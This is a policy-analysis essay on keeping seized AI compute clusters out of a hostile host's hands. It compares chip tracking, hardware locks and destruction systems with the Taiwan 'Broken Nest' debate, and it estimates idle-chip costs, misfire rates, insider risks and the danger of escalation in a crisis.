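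On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a program that reports where its chips are (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The program already monitors more than 100,000 accelerators. Nvidia describes it as read-only, meaning it can't change how a machine works. It could help detect a seizure, because thousands of chips would stop reporting at once, but it would not delay the host's use of them.

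### How soon locked chips could be ready

MIRI estimated that secure remote controls would take two to five years. Petrie gives no date, but says that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older accelerators takes even longer. Security blocks are part of the chip's circuits, so nobody can add them to an existing H100. Owners of existing chips could instead use a firmware lock or put their servers in tamper-responding enclosures.

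The companies that design accelerators would also have to cooperate. Chip designers often add circuits from other suppliers, so adding Petrie's blocks would not require an unusual process. But Nvidia has said that its chips will never have a kill switch, and the Chip Security Act would not force it to add one.

Once production began, locked chips could quickly make up most of the world's supply. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6 percent after 40. But a host that wanted to reach 10²⁴ FLOP would need only a few thousand unlocked chips, and would have good reason to seize or buy those first. The owner of a cluster in a risky location could reduce that danger by using the first locked chips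 there and bringing the older ones home.

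## Plans to disable Taiwan's chip factories in an invasion

The closest public debate about keeping computing equipment from a hostile state concerns chip factories in Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Since 2021, American and Taiwanese officials and scholars have argued over whether anyone should prepare to destroy or disable the factories if China invades.

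### The "Broken Nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest. According to Datacenter Dynamics, the paper was the US Army War College's most downloaded of 2021.

McKinney and Harris based their proposal on the belief that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris argued that if the prospect of defeat no longer deterred China, the United States and Taiwan should ensure that even a successful conquest would leave China worse off.

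Losing TSMC would harm China's economy because the country made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. Its high-tech industries would stall during a war, and the damage would last for years. McKinney and Harris thought this would worry the Communist Party, whose hold on power depends partly on economic growth.

China also has to believe the threat, so Taiwan's leaders could publicly commit to carrying it out. An automatic mechanism might destroy the factories once someone confirmed an invasion. The United States would prepare to evacuate TSMC's skilled workers. McKinney and Harris cite a precedent from Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

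McKinney and Harris don't expect this threat to be enough alone. They also propose economic sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war, and assurances that the United States would not support Taiwanese independence. Their strategy depends on Chinese leaders weighing costs against benefits, and they accept that China might one day invade regardless.

### Remote disabling of chipmaking machines

A less violent option became public three years later, when Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable TSMC's most advanced equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors on chips. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million.

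According to the full Bloomberg story, carried by TechCentral, ASML regularly services and updates the machines and can remotely force a shutdown as part of that work. ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and ASML confirmed to The Register only that its machines need a lot of maintenance. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would make the factory "non-operable", but did not describe a switch. It is unclear whether engineers at the factory could reverse a shutdown.

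McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, welcomed the news that the machines could be shut down remotely. He argued that a remote shutdown could reach all of them at nearly the same time with less risk of an accident, and that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government would make the threat more believable. But only 15 fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before the command arrived, so he recommended satellite links as a backup.

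The host of an AI cluster could cut the cables even more easily, so lapsing licences suit AI chips better than a shutdown command.

Newer reports add little about whether the switch works. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* covers ASML's denial that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Chinese engineers could have used such a machine to try to learn how to run it without ASML's help.

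In August 2026, 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* reported that a Beijing social media account focused on Taiwan wanted China to make promises to TSMC after unification, including control over its own business and closer ties to the mainland market. The people running the account evidently expect China to inherit working factories, or want their Taiwanese readers to think so.

### Would the factories stop anyway?

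Taiwanese officials have said that destroying the factories is unnecessary. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, denied a report of plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants. According to Taiwan News, he said that even if China owned TSMC, the company could not continue production without foreign components.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes the same case. The factories also depend on American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the US government could forbid these companies to supply or service the equipment. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Evertiq's *ASML* adds that the machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay during an invasion.

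McKinney replied that such statements almost invite China to take TSMC. He thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough way to run the factories, as they did with an older generation of lithography machines. His view is compatible with Chen's claim if production stops within weeks and resumes years later. Withholding parts could then keep China from using the factories during a war, but not permanently.

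### Would losing the factories deter China?

The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that chips matter much to China's decision about whether to invade, since China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were a poor farming society.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force argued in a reply to McKinney and Harris that the loss of the chip industry would be minor compared with the other economic costs of a war. Cliff (2022) agrees in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the exchange. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone are worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would probably end that trade. Cliff adds that Chinese leaders value unification almost entirely as a symbol, so outsiders cannot calculate how much those leaders would sacrifice for it. He still thinks that anything that increases China's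 losses from an invasion helps to deter one.

McKinney answers that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years but has not invaded because it stood to lose more than it would gain. Chips are now part of that calculation. He cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. One economist's opinion is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think. McKinney also concedes that the added deterrence is marginal and hard to measure.

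This objection is weaker for an AI cluster. China would gain territory and prestige from conquering Taiwan even if every factory were destroyed, but a host that seizes a data centre gains little except the hardware and any models stored there. If the host expects the chips to stop working within the hour, it loses most of its reason to seize them. But a host might instead want to punish the owner or deny it the use of the cluster during a dispute, and a disabled cluster would serve either purpose.

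### The cost to everyone else

At a conference in 2023, Representative Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected that it would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* cites an industry forecast that US output would fall by 11 percent if Taiwan's chip exports stopped. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's own military needs advanced chips to make missiles.

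McKinney thinks an invasion would cause enormous economic damage in any case. He also argues that Flournoy's objection makes sense only if other countries intend to keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said a war would destroy the company regardless of anyone's plans.

The stakes are much lower for a single cluster. The accelerators at the example site are worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices, less than 1/600 of Flournoy's figure. But under Plan A, the threatened data centres hold nearly all of the world's computing power, so the objection would be at least as strong as in Taiwan.

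### Withholding support from an AI cluster

Taiwanese officials would rely on withholding maintenance to disable the factories, while McKinney and Harris propose preparing to destroy them. Withholding maintenance requires no on-site device and cannot be triggered by accident, so a host would have little reason to object. But it disables accelerators far more slowly than lithography machines.

A finished accelerator does not need regular visits from its maker. The interruptions Meta counted while training Llama 3 give a rough idea of how long a cluster would last. Faults in accelerators or their memory caused about half of them. If each of those faults had permanently ruined one accelerator, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its accelerators in a year. The next table applies that rate to the example site, assuming 40 percent utilisation and no replacements.

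| Years without the maker's support | Accelerators left | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1 | 91,000 | 7.6 hours | 32 days |
| 3 | 76,000 | 9 hours | 38 days |
| 5 | 64,000 | 11 hours | 45 days |

The true losses could be higher, since old chips may fail more often and a host may maintain them badly, or lower, since many faults disappear after a restart. Even if the host lost half its accelerators every year, it could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours at the end of the first year.

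A factory's value lies in years of future production, so a slow decline would take away much of what an invader hoped to gain. A host that seizes an AI cluster, however, can finish a dangerous training run on the first day. Withholding support would still keep the host from expanding the cluster or replacing it with newer hardware, which might matter to a government that wanted a lasting AI industry.

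Expiring licences would make accelerators depend on outside help, much as EUV machines do, but the accelerators would need that help within an hour rather than within weeks or months. The owner would have to build in this dependence before delivery, and the host would have to accept it.

### Whether the host would agree

Taiwan's reaction to the American proposals shows how a host country might respond. After Moulton's remark, Defence Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any facility on the island, according to another Taiwan News report. Liberty Times points out that Moulton had offered the idea only as an example, "not because that's necessarily the best strategy". Hioe (2023) argues that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan would resist it militarily.

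The original proposal left the decision to Taiwan's leaders. But Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated to a senior Pentagon post, argued that it should not be left to Taiwan's government or military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared destroying the factories to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France, its recent ally, surrendered to Germany.

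China used the dispute to criticise the United States, with its foreign minister accusing Washington of secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". The Council on Foreign Relations warned that such talk would make the Taiwanese less willing to fight. McKinney complains that China's campaign nearly always failed to mention that China would have to invade first. A rival could run a similar campaign against an American data centre in the Gulf by telling local people that foreigners had put a bomb in their country.

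The remote switch seems to have caused less trouble. The day after the Bloomberg story, Taiwan's new technology minister implied that ASML could use its switch on the island's machines, according to McKinney. Taiwan may find a shutdown by its supplier easier to accept than an American bombing, especially if nobody gets hurt and engineers can restart the machines. Taiwan also has little choice, because nobody else sells EUV machines. But a country that wants to host a data centre might find another country willing to build one without a lock.

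However, Taiwan's officials were considering a measure aimed at China, while the owner of a cluster would be asking the host to accept one aimed at the host itself. An honest host loses nothing as long as the owner uses the lock only after a seizure, but the owner might also use it in a trade dispute.

A host might therefore ask for a share in the decision. The table compares four ways to divide control over a lock.

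| Who can stop the chips | Protection against seizure by the host | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | Strong, if the lock holds | The owner could stop the site in an unrelated dispute |
| The owner or the host, each acting alone | Equally strong | Either could stop the site in an unrelated dispute |
| The owner and the host, only together | None, because the host would refuse | The owner has no real safeguard |
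| The owner and a neutral agency, only together | Depends on how fast the agency decides | The agency might hesitate or yield to pressure |

The owner can let the host stop the chips, but must keep the ability to stop them without the host's consent. A neutral agency might be the best compromise if it agreed beforehand on what counts as a seizure and could act within an hour or so. Letting the host act alone would be far more dangerous if the mechanism permanently destroyed the chips, because the host could then threaten to ruin the owner's property.

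The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a seizure. China could hardly hide an invasion fleet, but a seizure by the host might be harder to recognize. The host might send in police with a court order, claim unpaid taxes, or replace the site's managers one at a time. An automatic system would need a clear rule for such cases, and the host, knowing the rule, could try to take control without triggering it.

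An owner who wants the lock to deter the host has to disclose it, even though disclosure gives the host time to look for a way around it. Keeping the lock secret would avoid the negotiation, but a host that later found it might see it as sabotage and seize the site in response.

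## Running costs and accidental destruction

A denial measure costs its owner money every year, even if nobody tries to seize the cluster. Keeping the chips in crates costs the most, because they lose their value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them. A lock or destruction system lets the owner use the chips, but it can activate by mistake.

### What an idle month costs

The 100,000 accelerators at the example site are worth about $31,000 each, or $3.1 billion in total. If they lose that value evenly over five years, leaving them idle costs about $52 million a month, or $620 million a year.

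*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models a 100-megawatt American data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's roughly $10 billion lifetime value. That is about $46 million a month, close to the figure for the example site, but the two numbers measure different losses. A developer whose building is late has usually not received its chips yet, so it postpones its largest expense along with its revenue, whereas an owner with chips in crates has already paid for them.

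An owner who leaves chips idle loses the revenue they would have earned. In the Carnegie model, the site takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first runs at full capacity. Idling the chips mainly saves electricity, which costs less than 5 percent of yearly revenue.

| Way of counting | Site | Cost of an idle month |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long delay before opening | 100 megawatts, Blackwell chips | $46 million |
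| Chips lose their value over five years | Example site, 100,000 H100s | $52 million |
| Chips lose their value over four years | Example site, 100,000 H100s | $65 million |
| Lost revenue on chips already bought | 100 megawatts, Blackwell chips | Nearly $200 million |

The revenue figure is the least certain. It assumes that the owner can charge $10 an hour for each chip and keep 70 percent of the chips busy, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their revenue estimates are much less reliable than their cost estimates. $52 million is a reasonable estimate for H100s, which are older and earn less, but it is probably too low for the newest chips.

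These losses count against a denial measure only if the owner would otherwise have used the chips. Plan A's cold reserve would be idle anyway, so storing its parts in two countries adds only the cost of the extra buildings and guards. If an agreement already bans training, the owner loses little by storing the cluster network abroad. But for a commercial data centre in the Gulf, keeping the chips in crates would remove the reason for building it.

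### Guards, ageing and repairs

Keeping five guards on duty at a store around the clock takes about 25 guards in total. At an assumed $100,000 each, they cost $2.5 million a year, less than half a percent of the loss from the idle chips.

Obsolescence costs far more, although chips hardly wear out in a dry warehouse. If they lose value evenly over five years, two years in crates would take away 40 percent of it, or $1.24 billion. The loss may be faster, since Nvidia has moved from releasing a new generation every two years to releasing one every year. If reassembly then takes two months, it costs the owner another $100 million.

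A lock or destruction system leaves the chips in use but slows repairs, because technicians need permission to open the equipment or have to send it away. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests about 9,000 accelerator faults a year at a site this size. If each fault takes a server with eight accelerators out of service and the security rules add a week to the repair, the site would lose 1.4 percent of its capacity, worth about $9 million a year.

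The next table combines these costs. It excludes the price of the lock or destruction system itself, and its figures are based on an assumed one-day stoppage for each false alarm at a locked site.

| Measure | Can the owner use the cluster? | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in guarded storage | No | $620 million in lost value, $2.5 million for guards |
| Cluster network in guarded storage, training already banned | Yes, to run existing models | $2.5 million for guards |
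| Reversible lock, one false alarm a year | Yes | $9 million for repairs, $1.7 million for the lost day |
| Destruction system, one false trigger in a thousand years | Yes | $9 million for repairs, $3.1 million in expected losses |

On these assumptions, the lock and the destruction system cost about the same, but only because the lock has a thousand times as many false alarms. One accidental destruction costs as much as losing 1,825 days of use, the chips' entire five-year life.

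The largest cost of a lock might come before the site opens. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site would lose $178 million if designing the lock and negotiating it with the host delayed the opening by three months. That is more than the example site would lose in five years from a destruction system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a false trigger each year. The $178 million figure is rough because the model calculates in whole years, which makes its results for shorter delays uneven.

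### Protective systems that did damage

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs South Korea's government computer systems, during work to move its lithium backup batteries from the computer rooms to the basement. The Service had decided on the move as a fire precaution after a data centre fire in Pangyo in 2022. According to *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025), the batteries stood within 60 centimetres of running servers.

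According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), government auditors found a year later that the contractors had illegally subcontracted the job to two firms not registered for electrical work. Those firms took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the ends of the cables. The auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire.

The data center fire burned for 22 hours and interrupted 647 government services, BEST Magazine reports. Restoring them all took 95 days, and 858 terabytes of government files were lost because nobody had kept a copy elsewhere. The Service put the damage at 59.7 billion won. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) gives the auditors' figure as 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), which is nearly six times as much because it includes the cost to society. Accidentally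 destroying an AI cluster's chips would also cost more than the price of the chips if hospitals or ministries relied on the cluster.

Security rules had made the fire more likely. Five months earlier, the National Fire Agency had wanted to inspect the building, but an official refused access because the server rooms were a security zone. The owner of a destruction system would have even stronger reasons to keep inspectors out. Firefighters might also hesitate to enter a building if nobody would tell them what was in the racks.

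Gas fire suppression resembles a destruction system in that it is built into the room and acts on all the equipment at once. It puts out a fire by flooding the room with a gas that does not harm electronics. In September 2016 ING Bank tested the gas system at its main data centre in Bucharest. The pressure was higher than expected, and the noise of the escaping gas, at more than 130 decibels, shook dozens of hard drives until they failed. "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage", a bank spokeswoman told Motherboard. DatacenterDynamics reports that the ten-hour outage affected more than a million customers.

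Whoever planned the test evidently did not expect the noise to do any harm. Noise would probably not hurt accelerators, which have no moving parts, but a device designed to disable them could have side effects that its designers did not foresee. Testing the device on a few spare servers first would cost much less than discovering those effects in a full hall.

Fire-suppression gas can also escape without a fire or a test. This happened on 18 April 2018 at a DigiPlex data centre near Stockholm, where Nasdaq kept servers for its Nordic exchanges. Quartz reports that the noise of the release stopped share trading in seven countries for several hours and that Nasdaq had to fly in new servers.

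In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and the water used to put out the fires damaged more equipment. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that six months later Amazon had restored only five services in each country, with more than 130 still disrupted in one and 140 in the other. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), Amazon has given up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* relays a Forbes report that customer credits cost the company about $150 million and that insurance did not cover the damage.

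It is unclear how much of this loss the water caused. The fires were real, and letting them burn would probably have done more damage. A destruction system that mistook the strikes for a seizure would have destroyed chips for no benefit, since nobody was trying to take them.

### How often a destruction system might misfire

Uptime Institute's *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018) reports from a survey that accidental discharges of fire suppression systems are three times as common as fires. The institute, which advises data centre operators, had 54 cases involving inert gas in its incident database. Fifteen of these were accidental discharges, two of which caused downtime. In another case, a manufacturing fault in the triggers emptied a 900-pound tank of a different agent into an unfinished room.

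Operators tolerate these accidents because they are usually cheap. Refilling that tank would have cost almost $25,000, and most discharges leave the equipment working. Operators would not tolerate a destruction system that went off by accident as often, because each accident would destroy equipment.

The survey also allows a very rough estimate of the yearly rate. Eleven percent of respondents had ever had a data centre fire, and three times as many accidental discharges would be about 33 per 100 respondents. If the respondents' experience covered ten years on average, which is a guess, that is about three discharges per 100 sites each year. This estimate is pessimistic, because engineers would surely build a destruction system more carefully than a fire extinguisher.

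The expected loss is simple to calculate:

expected yearly loss = chance of a false trigger in a year × value destroyed

The table applies this to the example site. The last column is for a hypothetical international agreement with 20 such sites, each with its own independent system.

| Chance of a false trigger per year | Expected yearly loss at one site | Chance of losing that site within five years | Chance of losing at least one of 20 sites within five years |
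|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.3 million | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.1 million | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | $31 million | 5% | 63% |
| 3 in 100 | $93 million | 14% | 95% |

An owner in a dangerous region might find some of these risks acceptable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million of cover. At that price, insuring the example site's accelerators would cost $155 million, five times the expected loss from a one-in-a-hundred chance of accidental triggering.

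The system's value also depends on how likely a seizure is. Suppose the chance of a seizure is one in 200 a year and the chance of a false trigger is one in 100. Two out of three activations would then be mistakes. The owner would be paying $31 million a year for a one-in-200 chance of needing the system, so it would be worth having only if keeping the chips from the host were worth at least $6.2 billion. Governments that fear a dangerous training run might well value it that highly. A company that only wants to protect its property would not, since it loses the chips in a seizure either way.

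Nobody could confirm a yearly misfire rate as low as one in 1,000 before relying on the system. If a system runs for n years without a misfire, we can be 95 percent confident that its yearly rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take 3,000 years of operation without a misfire, or 150 years at 20 sites.

Separate triggers in each rack would let the owner plan for accidental losses and learn from each failure, although the expected loss would stay the same, at one or two racks a year worth $2 million each. The example site has about 1,560 racks, so it would provide 3,000 rack-years of experience in two years. But two years without an accident would provide little evidence about faults that affect every rack at once, such as an error in the software that sends the command.

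Proving that the destruction works is easier. If it must ruin more than 99 percent of chips, engineers can show that it does with 95 percent confidence by testing it on 300 accelerators, provided all of them are ruined. The test would use up $9.3 million of new chips, but would cost much less if old ones of the same model are available.

### Requiring two signals out of three

Designers often reduce false alarms by requiring more than one signal. The gas system in one University of Illinois data centre discharges only if two smoke detectors trip, and only after a 30-second delay, according to the university's *TSDC Fire Suppression Procedures* (2023).

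A cluster could use three signals, for example lost contact with the owner's headquarters, missing reports from the inspectors, and sensors that detect strangers in the halls. Suppose that each signal has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year and a 5 percent chance of missing a real seizure. If p is either of these chances and the signals are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is:

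3p²(1 − p) + p³

This gives a false alarm rate of about 0.03 percent and a missed seizure rate of about 0.7 percent, both lower than with a single signal. The table compares this rule with stricter and looser ones.

| Rule | Chance of a false trigger per year | Chance of missing a seizure | Expected yearly loss if the trigger destroys the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 1% | 5% | $31 million |
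| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% | $92 million |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | $0.9 million |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% | $3,100 |

The false-trigger figures slightly overstate the risk, because they include two false alarms in the same year even if the first ends before the second begins.

A reversible lock can use a much more sensitive rule, closing on any one of the three signals. This rule misses only one seizure in 8,000. False alarms stop the site about three times a century, for an expected loss of roughly $50,000 a year. The owner could use this rule for the lock and require all three signals, or a human order, for destruction.

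These results all assume that the signals are independent, but in practice they often share a cause. In the Gulf, drone strikes damaged the buildings, started fires and led the authorities to cut the power. At a cluster with three signals, such a strike might break the link to headquarters, drive the inspectors into a shelter and bring firefighters into the halls. All three signals would then falsely indicate a seizure.

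Even a few shared causes of false alarms make a false trigger much more likely. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that affects all three signals, these shared events alone cause a false trigger in 0.1 percent of years. The total rate is then about 0.12 percent, four times the rate for independent signals, and the expected loss rises from $0.9 million to nearly $4 million a year. Requiring all three signals would hardly help, because a shared event sets off all three.

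The signals can also go wrong together for less obvious reasons, such as a shared power supply, software or maintenance firm. At Daejeon, workers from a single chain of subcontractors handled the whole battery job, and one mistake was enough to cause the accident. To reduce this risk, the owner of a cluster could buy its sensors from different companies and never let the same crew work on two of them on the same day. Switching the destruction system off during maintenance would prevent some accidents, but a host that learned the schedule would know when to seize the cluster.

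The chance of missing a seizure is harder to estimate, because the host would cause the miss on purpose. The 0.7 percent figure assumes that each signal fails by chance 5 percent of the time. But a host that knows the rule needs to defeat only two of the three signals, perhaps by leaving the network connected and forcing the inspectors to keep reporting. It can spend months preparing, so the true chance of a miss could be far higher.

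### Staff, insiders and hackers

Even fire-suppression systems designed to be safe for people can injure them. Inert gas puts out a fire by lowering the oxygen in the room from the normal 21 percent to about 12.5 percent. Uptime Institute warns that a gas tank with a broken valve can shoot through a solid wall and kill anyone in its way. A system strong enough to ruin thousands of accelerators would probably be more dangerous, particularly if it caused fires. Any lithium batteries that kept it working after the host cut the power would bring back the hazard that people at Daejeon were trying to remove.

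A warning period would let staff get out. The owner would lose little by waiting thirty seconds or even five minutes, provided that the host could not stop the process in that time. The system could also stay inactive while people are in the halls, but then the host could protect the chips by keeping people there. A lock avoids this problem because it harms nobody in the building, though people elsewhere may depend on the services it stops.

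Insiders are another danger. Brookings lists them among the threats to overseas AI sites, along with sabotage and foreign intelligence services. Suppose 50 people can each trigger the destruction alone, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance a year of doing so wrongly, out of anger, for a bribe or under threat. The combined chance is about one in 200 a year, and the expected annual loss is about $15 million. Requiring two people to act together would cut the risk to almost nothing if their decisions were independent, but a foreign agency that can bribe one employee may be able to bribe two.

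An insider could also use the system for blackmail, by threatening to ruin $3.1 billion of hardware in minutes unless paid a large ransom. A system that could only stop a locked site for a day would give them little to threaten with.

The owner also has to know who works on the equipment. At Daejeon the site manager reported that outside workers were coming, but the Service did not check who employed them or whether they were qualified. One of the two main contractors missed all ten progress meetings, and nobody followed up. Workers supervised this poorly could tamper with a trigger without anyone noticing, either to set it off later or to keep it from ever working.

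The trigger would be an attractive target because hackers could disable the cluster with a single valid command instead of breaking into thousands of servers. The owner can require signatures from several people and keep the trigger off the cluster's ordinary networks, but the trigger still needs some way to receive a command from headquarters.

A trigger that acts when a signal stops is even easier to abuse, because an attacker only has to interrupt the signal for long enough, for instance by cutting cables or jamming a satellite link, rather than forge one. If the trigger closes a lock, the site loses some hours of work, at a cost of about $71,000 an hour for the example site. If it destroys the chips, anyone who can block the signal for long enough can ruin the site. Owners should use this kind of trigger only for reversible measures, and a lock is reversible only while its signing keys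 survive.

### A false trigger in a crisis

An accident can do the most harm when governments already expect an attack. If a destruction system had gone off by mistake at an American cluster in the Gulf in the first week of March 2026, nearly everyone would have blamed Iran, and the United States might have retaliated before anyone had examined the site.

The cause could take days to establish. The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018) reports that investigators of the accident near Stockholm needed some days to work out that noise from the gas had destroyed the drives. They took that long even though the site was peaceful and everyone wanted to know the cause. In Bucharest, the accident also knocked out ING's communications, so the bank could not explain to its customers what had happened. A government that lost a cluster abroad might have to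 decide how to respond with even less information, and the host might close the site to foreign investigators.

The danger would be far greater under Plan A. If most American chips in Mongolia failed at the same time, the United States could reasonably suspect that China had carried out its threat or was about to attack. It might destroy China's data centres in Canada in return, and both countries would lose most of their computing power because of a fault in one system. If a faulty lock stopped the American chips without destroying them, China could prove its good faith by helping to restart them. The United States would lose a few days of work and have less reason to retaliate immediately.

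Sabotage could also pass for an accident. A state that wanted to ruin a rival's cluster might trigger the cluster's own self-destruct system, leaving the owner to explain an apparent malfunction. A system that only locks the chips is less useful to a saboteur, because the owner can restart them whether or not anyone finds out who locked them.

The parties could agree to report any activation within an hour, give each other's investigators access and wait a fixed time before retaliating. The waiting period would be easier to keep with a lock, since the injured side's losses would not be permanent. A destruction system may ruin the sensors and their memory along with the chips, leaving investigators without evidence. Before it acts, the trigger should therefore send several countries a signed record of every signal it has received.
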